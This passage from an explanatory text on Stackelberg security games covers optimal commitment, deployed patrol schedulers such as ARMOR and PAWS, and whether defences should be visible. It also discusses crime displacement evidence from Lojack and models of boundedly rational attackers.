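Without the favourable rule there may be no best policy, naive as the rule sounds. A leader who plays a 49% of the time makes d strictly better for the follower and gets 2.49. Playing a 49.9% of the time gives 2.499, and the payoff keeps rising as the leader moves closer to 50%, but it never reaches 2.5. The tram company that wanted the lowest inspection rate above zero had the same problem. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to the payoff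 it would get under the favourable rule, by adjusting its probabilities slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the action the leader wants.

That result concerns the payoff, but the policy that achieves it may still be fragile. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that, when a game's payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, with probability one the leader has a single best commitment. That commitment is either a single action or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. This happens in the example because the leader gains from raising the probability of action *a* until the follower is about to switch, so the best mixture is exactly where the follower becomes indifferent.

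A cautious leader can accept a slightly lower payoff to make the follower less likely to choose c. If the leader plays a 40% of the time, it gets 2.4, only 0.1 less than the theoretical best, and a follower who chose c would give up 0.2. At 49%, the follower would give up only 0.02, which he might easily overlook. The problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff.

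### Security games

In a security game, a defender spreads a limited number of guards or other resources over a set of targets, and an attacker chooses one target to attack. The earlier example of the guard and the thief with two doors is a security game. Each player's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is covering it. Covering a target improves the defender's payoff from an attack there and worsens the attacker's. The defender's policy can be described by a coverage probability for each target.

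Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, which are worth 6 and 3 to the attacker if unguarded and 0 if guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard is at the richer target with probability c and at the poorer one otherwise, attacking the richer target yields 6(1 − c) on average, and attacking the poorer one yields 3c.

| Guard's time at the richer target | Attack on the richer target yields | Attack on the poorer target yields | Defender's expected loss |
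|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Half | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Two-thirds | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best coverage puts the guard at the richer target 2/3 of the time and at the other 1/3, which holds the expected loss to 2. Splitting the guard's time evenly is no better than leaving the guard at the richer target every night, because unpredictability helps only if the probabilities reflect what each target is worth.

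The same reasoning works for more targets. If a successful attack on target i is worth v_i to the attacker and a failed one is worth nothing, covering the target with probability 1 − L/v_i reduces the attacker's expected gain there to L. The defender makes L as low as the number of guards allows. In the example, L is 2, so a third target worth only 1 would get no coverage, since the attacker can expect 2 elsewhere.

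### Hostility and self-interest

A defender and an attacker often value the same targets differently. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard protects three targets. The attacker gets 1 from any unguarded target and 0 from a guarded one, so he values all three equally. The defender gets 0 when an attack succeeds, but 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target.

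A defender who assumes a purely hostile attacker uses the maximin strategy, which covers the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The defender's expected reward is then 6/11, or about 0.55, whichever target the attacker chooses. The target where a capture is worth least gets the most coverage, because a purely hostile attacker would otherwise go there to deny the defender the larger rewards.

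The attacker in this game wants only to avoid capture, so he goes to the target with the least coverage. If the defender covers each target with probability 1/3, he is indifferent, and under the favourable tie-breaking rule he attacks the third target, which gives the defender an expected reward of 1. The defender can get almost as much without relying on the rule by covering the targets with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. The attacker then strictly prefers the third target, and the defender's expected reward is 0.96.

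The extra reward comes with a risk. If the attacker is purely hostile, he will choose the first target and the defender can expect only 0.34, whereas the maximin strategy guarantees 0.55 against any attacker. The choice between the two policies therefore depends on how sure the defender is of the attacker's aims.

### Computing the best commitment

In larger games, computers can find the best commitment with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the method in 2006. Write x_i for the probability that the leader takes action i, and U_L and U_F for the two players' payoffs. For each follower action j, the program finds the probabilities that maximise

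Σ_i x_i U_L(i, j)

subject to

Σ_i x_i U_F(i, j) ≥ Σ_i x_i U_F(i, k) for every other follower action k.

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The first formula is the leader's expected payoff when the follower plays j, and the constraint makes j a best response. The leader solves one program for each follower action and keeps the solution with the highest payoff. A program has no solution if its follower action is never a best response.

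In the game with rows a and b, let x be the probability of a. The follower gets x from column c and 1 − x from column d, so there are two programs:

- For c to be a best response, x must be at least 1/2. The leader gets x, which is highest at x = 1, for a payoff of 1.
- For d to be a best response, x must be at most 1/2. The leader gets 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, which is highest at x = 1/2, for a payoff of 2.5.

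The second solution is better, so the leader commits to the even mixture.

This method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game's payoff table. Conitzer notes that no polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. But two common complications make the Stackelberg problem hard as well.

The problem is harder when the leader doesn't know who the attacker is. Airport police may face terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals, who want different things and respond differently to the same patrols. The leader can give each type a probability, but must then consider every combination of their responses. With five types and ten possible targets, the method would have to solve 10⁵ linear programs, one for each combination. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly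 solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

The standard program has a variable for every possible guard assignment, and ten guards can cover fifty targets in more than ten billion ways. In *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) instead choose the probability that each guard covers each target, which requires far fewer variables. When each guard covers a single target, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that some probability distribution over complete assignments produces exactly those probabilities.

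The shortcut can fail when guards cover several targets at once. Imagine four flights, A to D. One air marshal can cover either A and B or C and D, and another can cover either A and D or B and C. If each marshal chooses evenly between the two options, the probabilities for each flight add up to 1, so all four flights seem fully covered. In reality, the two marshals always share a flight, and one flight has nobody on board. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr worked out which scheduling constraints make the problem hard:

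| What one guard can cover | Interchangeable guards | Guards with different limits |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Fast | Fast |
| Two targets, one from each of two groups | Fast | NP-hard |
| Any permitted pair of targets | Fast | NP-hard |
| Sets of three or more targets | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The second row includes marshals who take one flight out of the United States and another back.

### Los Angeles airport and the air marshals

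The best-known application is ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), which Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) describe in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. The airport's police did not have enough officers to watch every road and terminal all the time. They began using ARMOR in August 2007 to decide where and when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November to assign dog units to terminals.

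Police experts estimate how much an attack on each part of the airport would benefit various types of attacker and harm the defender. The software then computes the best mixed strategy and draws a schedule from it. Its solver handles the attacker types without listing every combination of their responses, although its running time can grow exponentially. Officers can override a schedule, and the software warns them when a change might make it worse.

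The earlier practice was easy to exploit. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that the police used to set up one checkpoint a day and leave it in place all day. Its location followed a fixed, repeating sequence, so anyone who watched for long enough could predict it.

The US Federal Air Marshal Service uses a similar program, IRIS, to assign armed marshals to commercial flights. The flights are the targets and the marshals are the guards. Scheduling is harder than at the airport because a marshal has to fly a whole tour that returns to its starting point, and can join only tours that fit the marshal's current location and available time. Bulinski and colleagues list later systems that plan Coast Guard patrols, ticket inspections on public transport and patrols against poachers.

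### Measuring whether it works

Taylor and colleagues, who include some of ARMOR's developers, report that in the game-theoretic model, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected reward than six units assigned uniformly at random. This shows how much weighting the targets can matter. However, the comparison uses the same payoffs that ARMOR optimises, so it is not a test of whether those payoffs are right.

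They also checked how sensitive the schedules were to some assumptions. Multiplying the defender's losses from successful attacks by four left the schedule unchanged with one or three checkpoints, and changed it only slightly with two. Making attackers break ties at random, or against the police, had little effect on the expected reward. This suggests that assuming attackers break ties in the police's favour does little harm at this airport, though it can matter a great deal in other games.

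In laboratory experiments, paid volunteers played the attacker in a game against pirates, who defended their gold with either ARMOR's method or uniform randomisation. ARMOR's method earned the defender more in every condition, whether the volunteers could see the defender's strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. This is better evidence than the model alone because real people chose the attacks, though volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like terrorists.

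Evidence from the airport is thinner. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints uncovered firearms, in one case more than a dozen. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but inconclusive. Without a comparable count from the old schedule, no one can tell how many of these weapons it would have missed. The police had also received more money and now ran several checkpoints at once, which would probably have led to more finds under any schedule. Police officials and outside experts praised the system, but its effect can't be measured from their opinions.

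Such a system is mainly meant to deter attacks, and measuring deterrence requires knowing how many attacks would have happened without the system. In principle, the police could switch ARMOR on and off on different days and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and possibly unethical. It would also repeat the mistake in the self-driving car experiment, because attackers who knew about the switching would respond to the combined policy.

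When attacks are rare, counting them cannot show within any reasonable period whether a defence works. Suppose that an airport would suffer one attack every twenty years on average, and that a new schedule halves the rate. If attacks occur independently, the probability of ten years without one rises from about 61% to 78%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the schedule had worked. More common offences provide more data, but those data are also ambiguous. If checkpoints found fewer guns each year, people might have stopped bringing them or learned to avoid the checkpoints.

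### What has to be true

The leader must be able to commit itself in a way that the follower believes. One way is to build a reputation. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) analyses this approach for followers who cannot tell some of the leader's actions apart. The leader can then build a reputation only for how often it chooses between actions that look different to the follower.

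A defender assigning air marshals to flights can sometimes do better by leaving one flight less protected, so that an attacker prefers it to a flight where an attack would do more harm. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a marshal who has to be on board anyway could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger. But the marshal would then have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and attackers would have to believe that commitment.

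The leader also needs to know the follower's payoffs, but the follower sees the policy itself and needs the leader's payoffs only to break ties. Pita and colleagues claim that ARMOR's schedules are optimal only if the rewards are accurate. In the two-target example, suppose that the richer target is worth 9 to both sides but the defender believes it is worth 6. Coverage of 2/3 then leaves an expected loss of 3, whereas coverage of 3/4 would have reduced it to 2.25. A defender that faces the same attackers repeatedly can try to learn their payoffs, though the attackers then have a reason to mislead it.

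In this model, the follower knows the leader's probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. Real attackers may know less than this, and so may respond to a different policy from the one the leader chose. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the leader can then be unable to get the full Stackelberg payoff, even when followers have seen it act many times. Other attackers may know where the guard is tonight, which makes randomising useless. The guard in the two-target example can then do no better than stand at the richer target and lose 3.

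Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study this second case in computer networks. They think network administrators need clear instructions and find random ones hard to carry out, so their defender places intrusion detectors without randomising. They treat the Stackelberg game, in which the intruder learns exactly where the detectors are, as the worst case. They compare it with two other cases, one where the intruder has only probabilistic beliefs about the placement and one where the intruder knows nothing.

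Finally, the follower has to choose a best response, which people often fail to do. In a zero-sum game this can only help the leader, who gains whatever the follower loses by a mistake. In the game with rows a and b, however, a follower who mistakenly plays c against a 49% mixture lowers his own payoff by 0.02 points and the leader's by 2.

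## What the opponent can see, and where attacks move

Defenders partly control how much of their defence an attacker can see. Police can patrol in marked or unmarked cars, a bank can publish its fraud rules or keep them secret, and a shop can display its cameras or hide them. These decisions belong in the environment model because opponents respond to what they believe about the policy, so the same patrol can draw different responses depending on whether it is public.

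### When it doesn't matter whether the attacker watches

A defender should play a Stackelberg strategy if attackers are watching. If they aren't, both sides in effect move at the same time, and the usual recommendation is a Nash equilibrium strategy. In the game with rows a and b, these were different policies: the Stackelberg strategy was an even mixture and the Nash strategy was always a. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can play it without knowing whether attackers are watching.

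Their proof requires that the attacker hit only one target and that any subset of a feasible schedule also be feasible. A schedule is the set of targets that one guard covers on one assignment, so a guard who can check terminals 1 and 2 on a single round must also be able to check terminal 1 alone. Los Angeles airport meets the second condition trivially, since each checkpoint or dog unit covers one place, but the air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back.

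The argument uses minimax strategies, which hold the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible. Suppose that a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with a payoff of 5, when a minimax strategy would have held it to 3. The defender could start from the minimax strategy and reduce coverage at the targets the attacker favoured under the Stackelberg strategy until they yielded slightly more than 3. The attacker would still choose one of them. But because these targets now yield about 3 instead of 5, they must have more coverage than under the Stackelberg strategy, and more coverage at the attacked target always helps the defender. So the supposed Stackelberg strategy was not the defender's best. The argument needs the subset condition so that the defender can reduce coverage at some targets without changing it at the rest.

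It remains to show that every minimax strategy belongs to some Nash equilibrium. This requires the attacker to spread his attacks so that the defender cannot gain by moving its guards. Korzhyk and colleagues find the attack probabilities by solving a zero-sum version of the game and then rescaling them, so that targets where a guard matters more to the defender receive fewer attacks.

The result leaves open where attacks fall and how much the defender can expect. In the game where catching the attacker is worth 1, 2 or 3 at three different targets, covering each target a third of the time is right whether or not the attacker watches. An attacker who can't watch spreads his attacks in the proportions 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the defender expects 0.55. If the attacker can watch, the defender can use practically the same coverage to steer him to the third target and expect almost 1.

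When the subset condition fails, the defence itself can change. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a guard who can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. Targets 3 and 4 never tempt the attacker. The payoffs at the other two are:

| | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
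| Target 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −3 |

The defender much prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If the guard covers targets 1 and 2 with probability x, the attacker expects 5 − 3x from target 1 and 4 − x from target 2, so he is willing to attack target 1 as long as x is at most 1/2. If the attacker can observe how the guard's time is split, the guard should spend half of it on targets 3 and 4, which gives the defender 9.5. If the attacker can't observe the split, the defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, since nobody attacks them. The attacker works out that the guard will always be at targets 1 and 2 and chooses target 2, which leaves the defender with −2.

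Such cases seem to be uncommon when there is one attack. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. When schedules covered two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy generally failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and this share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. This suggests that such cases are rare for the air marshals, who have very many possible tours, though random payoffs may not resemble theirs.

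### Attackers who can strike twice

The same experiments found far more disagreement when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, even where each guard covered a single target. An example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows why. The defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker hits two of them. Target 1 is so sensitive that the defender loses 10 from an attack there even if it is guarded, and 11 if it is not. The defender loses 3 from an attack on target 2 or target 3, or nothing if that target is guarded. The attacker gains 3 from hitting target 1 and gains 2 from hitting either of the others, and a guard reduces any of these gains by 2.

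A guard at target 1 does little good once an attack is under way, so its main use is to be seen. If the guard is there two-thirds of the time and at each of the others one-sixth of the time, all three targets are equally attractive, and a sliver of extra coverage at target 1 sends both attacks elsewhere. An attacker who can't see the guard hits target 1 regardless. The defender then does best to forget target 1 and divide the guard's time between the other two. The expected payoffs to the defender are:

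| Time at targets 1, 2 and 3 | Attacker watches | Attacker doesn't watch |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | −5 | −12.8 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

In the right-hand column, the attacker expects the guard to ignore target 1. Guarding target 1 is then the better policy once the probability that the attacker is watching exceeds about 4%, because the guard loses so little by being there when nobody notices.

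For the general case, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a game in which the defender commits to its probabilities and the attacker then learns them with probability p_obs. Otherwise he must rely on what he expects the defender to do. At p_obs = 1 this is the Stackelberg model, and at p_obs = 0 it is the game with simultaneous moves. In between, the best plan may match neither. But a strategy that is both Stackelberg and Nash remains an equilibrium choice at every value of p_obs, so a defender with such a strategy doesn't need to estimate p_obs. They offer the model as a starting point for research, and it is hard to solve for large games because the defender has infinitely many probability distributions to choose from.

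### Hiding the rule or hiding the draw

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily replace, should need protecting. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system", which is still the standard assumption when researchers test a security measure.

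In a randomised patrol, the rule (two-thirds of nights at the richer target) resembles the cipher, and tonight's draw resembles the key. Managers, trainers and former employees all know the rule, and changing it takes effort. Few people need to know tonight's draw, and if it leaks, tomorrow's draw restores the protection.

In zero-sum games, a defender loses nothing by following Kerckhoffs's principle, since a maximin strategy works equally well whether or not the attacker knows it. However, the attacker does benefit from learning which action the defender has randomly drawn from that strategy.

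A small network from Kouam and Rass shows how much a defender can gain by hiding the result of a random draw. An intruder can take either of two short routes, each with an 80% chance of reaching the target before the defender's next inspection, or a long one with a 35% chance. The defender has one detector and doesn't randomise, so a fully informed intruder takes a short route without a detector and succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose the defender instead tossed a coin each time to decide which short route to watch, and announced this rule. Each short route would then work 40% of the time, which is still better for the intruder than the long one. Hiding the draw therefore halves the intruder's chances, even though the rule is public. Hiding the rule too wouldn't help against an intruder who picks a short route at random, since he already meets the detector half the time.

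The strongest argument for hiding the rule is that uninformed attackers may choose badly and predictably. For example, the guard with targets worth 6 and 3 loses 2 a night on average with the best mixture. If uninformed attackers always choose the richer target, a guard who secretly stands there every night loses nothing while the secret holds and 3 a night once attackers learn it. If q is the probability that the attacker knows, the expected loss is 3q, which is less than the published mixture's 2 when q is below 2/3. But if uninformed attackers choose between the targets at random, the guard loses 1.5 a night on average even while the secret holds, and secrecy is better only when q is below 1/3. A defender who relies on secrecy therefore has to estimate both how uninformed attackers choose and how likely a leak is, which the published mixture doesn't require.

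Outside zero-sum games, secrecy can also stop a defender from steering the attacker, as it would for the guard who covers targets 3 and 4 so that others will notice. Publicity can help the defender if both sides would rather the attack went to one target than another, or didn't happen at all, but not if their interests are strictly opposed.

The value of secrecy also varies with the layout of the defended system. Kouam and Rass tested their informed, partly informed and uninformed intruders on attack graphs, which map how an intruder can move from one compromised component to the next. The graph for the MiR100, a mobile robot for warehouses and factories, has 16 nodes and few alternative routes. The best detector positions on it were the same for all three intruders. With five detectors, the intruder succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest paths.

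The graph for Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application, has 33 nodes and four largely separate lines of attack. Kouam and Rass report that detector positions chosen for a fully informed intruder gave less protection on this graph than was possible against one with uncertain beliefs. A defender who uses those positions misses some protection but is in no more danger than planned for, because their proof implies that an intruder with mistaken beliefs can't do better against a given set of detectors than one who knows where they are. Getting the extra protection also requires the defender to know how the intruder's beliefs are distributed, an assumption Kouam and Rass justify by supposing that the defender planted the clues. They also assume perfect detectors, so the percentages are more useful for comparing placements than for predicting real break-ins.

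### Withholding a rule that keeps changing

Hiding the rule can hurt a defender that is still learning what the rule should be. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies classifiers that accept or reject people who can change some of their features, for example by retaking a test. People arrive one at a time, and in the standard model each sees the current rule before responding. Shao and colleagues assume instead that people see only past rules, as when applicants know a university's previous cut-off scores but not this year's. People then respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which a rule's weight shrinks by a factor γ with every round.

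Withholding the current rule increases the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or k_in, depending on the situation. Here k_in is the largest number of different starting profiles that people could disguise as the same one. Shao and colleagues also give an algorithm that limits the increase to roughly the product of the two factors.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because applicants respond to a weighted average of past and current rules. Suppose the university has long accepted people with profile L, learns that it should accept profile R instead, and changes its classifier. Qualified applicants who could adopt either profile keep choosing L until the new rule outweighs the old one in their average, and the classifier wrongly rejects them in the meantime. After m rounds the new rule has a weight of 1 − γ^m, which takes seven rounds to pass one half at γ = 0.9 and 69 rounds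 at γ = 0.99. If the university had announced the change, the first applicant would have chosen R.

The factor k_in comes from lost information. Someone who can see that no available change will get her accepted has no reason to change her profile, so if she is wrongly rejected, the classifier can be updated using her true profile. Someone who is guessing may change her profile and still be rejected. Many different people could have adopted the new profile, so the mistake doesn't show which of them the classifier should have accepted.

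These are worst-case results for learning algorithms that don't randomise, and they assume that some rule would make no mistakes once people had responded to it. We can infer little from them about average cases. They also cover rules that are revealed late, not rules that stay secret permanently. A bank whose fraud rules never come out is in a different position, though fraudsters can still learn something from each payment it blocks. But when a rule changes often and does become known, withholding the latest version can leave people responding to the defender's old mistakes.

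### A small model of displacement

An attacker who sees a defence may attack a different target. Let v_i be the payoff he expects from target i, d_i how much a visible defence reduces it, and w his payoff from attacking nothing. He chooses the target with the highest v_i − d_i, if that exceeds w.

Suppose three parked cars are worth 5, 4 and 3 to a thief, and w is 2. If an alarm takes 3 off the value of the first car, he steals the second instead, and the number of thefts doesn't change. If w were 4.5, the same alarm would prevent any theft. How much crime moves therefore depends heavily on how good the thief's next option is, which the owner of the alarm may know nothing about.

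A single defender with several targets can account for attacks moving between them. The guard's best mixed strategy over two targets leaves both equally attractive, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. Separate owners have no incentive to protect each other's targets, and each may be content for the thief to move to a neighbour's.

Hiding the defence changes the thief's incentives. Suppose each car is worth 4 to him, but one of the three has a tracking device, and stealing that car leads to an arrest, which he values at −5. With w still at 2, a thief who can see the tracker steals one of the other cars and gets 4. If he knows only that one of the three has a tracker, a theft is worth (4 + 4 − 5)/3 = 1 on average, which is less than w, so he leaves all three alone. The hidden tracker protects the other two cars only because the thief knows that one of the three has a tracker. As before,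 he knows the rule but not the result of the draw.

### Trackers that thieves could and couldn't identify

Lojack, a radio transmitter the size of a deck of cards, allows a test of this reasoning. Installers hide it in a car, and it transmits only after the owner reports a theft and someone activates it remotely. No sticker shows that a car has one.

In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had a Lojack tracker. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while the rates of other crimes changed little. The US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), puts the effect at one fewer theft per year for every three trackers installed in central cities. The owner and the insurer received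 less than 10% of the total benefit. Almost all the rest went to other car owners, which suggests that far too few people would buy a tracker for their own sake.

The summary also reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack arrived. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes in the same years could account for part of the drop. Lojack could also have reduced theft by helping police lock up thieves and close workshops that dismantled stolen cars for parts, which would protect other cars even if thieves never thought about trackers. The arrest rate for stolen cars with Lojack was three times as high as for those without, and the device led police in Los Angeles to 53 such workshops.

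In Mexico, thieves could tell from a new car's model and state whether it was likely to carry a Lojack tracker. Ford had agreed to install Lojack free in certain new models in four states only, and its dealers advertised this in local media. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied insurers' records of thefts across the country from 1999 to 2004. The protected cars' risk of theft fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the programme, so thefts that moved across state borders offset a little under a fifth of the reduction.

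Gonzalez-Navarro measured the programme's effect by comparing each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state, the age of the cars and the number sold. If he had compared the four states with the others, thefts that moved from protected cars to the comparison group would have counted twice, as a fall in the first group and a rise in the second, and the trackers would have looked more effective than they were. Comparing each group with its own past avoids this, but it assumes that nothing else changed the groups' risk when the trackers arrived.

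He found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other car models in the four states. He suggests that many of them stole to supply a market in parts for particular models, so the same car in another state was a better substitute than a different car on the same street. In terms of the small model, v_i was higher for distant cars of the right model than for nearby cars of the wrong one.

The two countries fit the prediction that hidden protection helps the neighbours and recognisable protection can hurt them. They also differ in many other ways, including their police and their markets for stolen cars, so the comparison is not a controlled test of visibility. Even in Mexico, the recorded reduction was more than five times the recorded displacement. The data cover only insured cars and can't show whether some thieves turned to other crimes.

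Gonzalez-Navarro argues that a state government counting only its own thefts will spend too much on measures that push thieves into other states, so a national government may be better suited to deal with highly mobile crimes.

### How often attacks move

Attackers can change their method as well as their target. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. After American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors did nothing to prevent, became more common. A study that counted only hijackings would have missed this increase. Because airports installed the detectors at about the same time, the finding depends on how well a statistical model can separate their effect from that of other events in the early 1970s.

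Prevention does more than move crime around. Gonzalez-Navarro himself notes that earlier researchers had struggled to find displacement from place to place. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better lighting, cameras and locks in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). Of 574 tests for side effects, 26% found displacement and 27% found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the places, times or offences the measure targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall calculation, the measures tended to prevent more crime than they moved to nearby areas.

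Both results are compatible with an attacker who picks the best remaining option. A burglar may not know exactly where the new cameras end, and so avoid the neighbouring streets as well. Many offenders also have no second option nearly as good as the first, so w exceeds every remaining option and they stop.

The 26% is a share of tests, though, not of crimes, and evaluators can find displacement only where they look for it. Most studies of displacement between places look at the areas next to the protected one. In Mexico, they would have been looking in the wrong place, because the thefts that moved went to the same models of car in other states. To find out where attacks have gone, evaluators therefore need some idea of what the attackers wanted.

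## Predicting opponents who do not optimise perfectly

A best response depends only on which option has the highest expected payoff for the opponent, so a tiny error about his payoffs can change the prediction. In the earlier game, catching the attacker is worth 1, 2 and 3 to the defender at the first, second and third targets, which the defender covers with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. If the attacker values every target at 1, he expects 0.68 from the third target and 0.66 from either of the others, so he attacks the third and the defender gets 0.96. If he really values the first target at 1.04, he expects 0.69 there and attacks it instead, so a 4% error about one payoff reduces the defender's reward by nearly two-thirds, to 0.34.

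Real attackers also make mistakes. One remedy is to predict a probability for every possible attack instead of naming a single one.

### Quantal response

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed the quantal response model in the 1990s. It assumes that people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. An attacker who expects a payoff of U_i from target i chooses it with probability

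q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j),

where λ measures how precisely he chooses. This is the softmax rule from reinforcement learning, with λ as the inverse of the temperature.

Suppose an attacker gains 2 from attacking target A and 1 from attacking target B, while the defender loses 1 if A is attacked and 5 if B is attacked. At λ = 1, the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 for A and e ≈ 2.72 for B, so the attacker chooses A with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73%.

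| λ | Attacks A | Attacks B | Expected loss at A | Expected loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The defender can afford one measure, such as a backup copy, that halves its loss at one target without changing what the attacker gains. A defender who expects the attacker to best-respond would protect A. Under quantal response, protecting B is better whenever λ is below about 1.6, because an attacker that careless hits B often enough that halving the larger loss there saves more on average.

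A visible guard also changes the attacker's payoffs, so the defender must recompute the attack probabilities for each level of coverage. The guard with targets worth 6 and 3 should always stand at the richer target if the attacker chooses at random (λ = 0). At λ = 1, the guard should cover that target about 70% of the time, and as λ grows, the best coverage approaches the two-thirds that is optimal in the Stackelberg model.

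The prediction also becomes less sensitive to small changes in the attacker's payoffs. In the game with three targets, an attacker with λ = 5 hits the first target 32% of the time if he values it at 1 and 35% of the time if he values it at 1.04. The defender must estimate λ, usually by finding the value that makes past choices most likely. The estimate holds only for the payoff units it was fitted in. An attacker with λ = 1 when payoffs are in thousands of dollars has λ = 0.001 when they are in dollars.

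### Human attackers in the laboratory

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested another correction on students at the University of Southern California. In each game, three pirates guarded three of eight doors, and a student chose one door to rob. The screen showed both sides' payoffs. Before choosing, the student saw either where the pirates had stood in 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds or the exact probability of meeting a pirate at each door. Students started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. Across all the experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games.

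The new method, COBRA, changes the best-response model in two ways. It allows for an attacker who picks any option within ε of his best, and plans for whichever of these hurts the defender most. It also allows for anchoring, people's tendency to treat all possibilities as equally likely until evidence persuades them otherwise. If the defender uses one of its n possible arrangements with probability x, the attacker acts as if the probability were

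α/n + (1 − α)x.

For example, if a guard watches one of two doors 80% of the time and α is 0.5, the attacker acts as if the guard watches that door 65% of the time.

When students had not seen how the guards were placed, COBRA put the guards behind the few doors that look best to someone who expects them to be spread evenly. Most students chose those doors. COBRA did significantly better here than the exact best-response model in three of the four payoff structures.

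Anchoring should disappear when students know the exact probabilities, so Pita and colleagues set α to zero for that case in their main version of COBRA. They also ran a version that kept α at the value for five observations, and expected it to do badly. But in one payoff structure it lost the defender only 0.33 points a game on average, against 2.19 for the exact model. People may lean towards assuming even coverage even when they know the true figures. However, the evidence for this comes from the doors they chose, so α could also reflect some other kind of carelessness.

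The exact model won in one case, significantly outperforming every alternative against fully informed students in the third payoff structure, where an attacker's small mistakes hurt the defender less. Pita and colleagues had chosen the other three structures so that small mistakes would hurt the defender, so COBRA's advantage may be smaller in games chosen at random. Even so, simple baselines sometimes beat the exact model, which ARMOR uses at Los Angeles airport. This qualifies the earlier pirate experiments, in which ARMOR's method beat uniform randomisation every time.

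Pita, John and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* that the defender's loss can be arbitrarily large if the attacker chooses an option just outside COBRA's sharp boundary at ε. Quantal response has no such boundary, and the defence that Rong Yang and colleagues built on it in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011) outperformed COBRA against human players.

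All these people played each game once. Debarun Kar and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), brought the same players back over several weeks while the defender refitted its model between rounds. Collecting data on more attacks in the early rounds did not make the models reliable, because those attacks covered too narrow a range of situations. Kar and colleagues did better with a model that accounted for players' past successes and failures and for how people distort probabilities.

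### Patrols against poachers

Rangers record the snares they find, so researchers can test such models outside the laboratory. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) plans foot patrols using estimates of where animals live and where poachers will strike. Early work on PAWS used models related to quantal response.

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar and colleagues compared 41 models on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A set of decision trees, which sort places by yes-or-no questions, predicted attacks better than the models based on quantal response. In a one-month field test, rangers following the predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of unset elephant snares. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't show what rangers would have found elsewhere.

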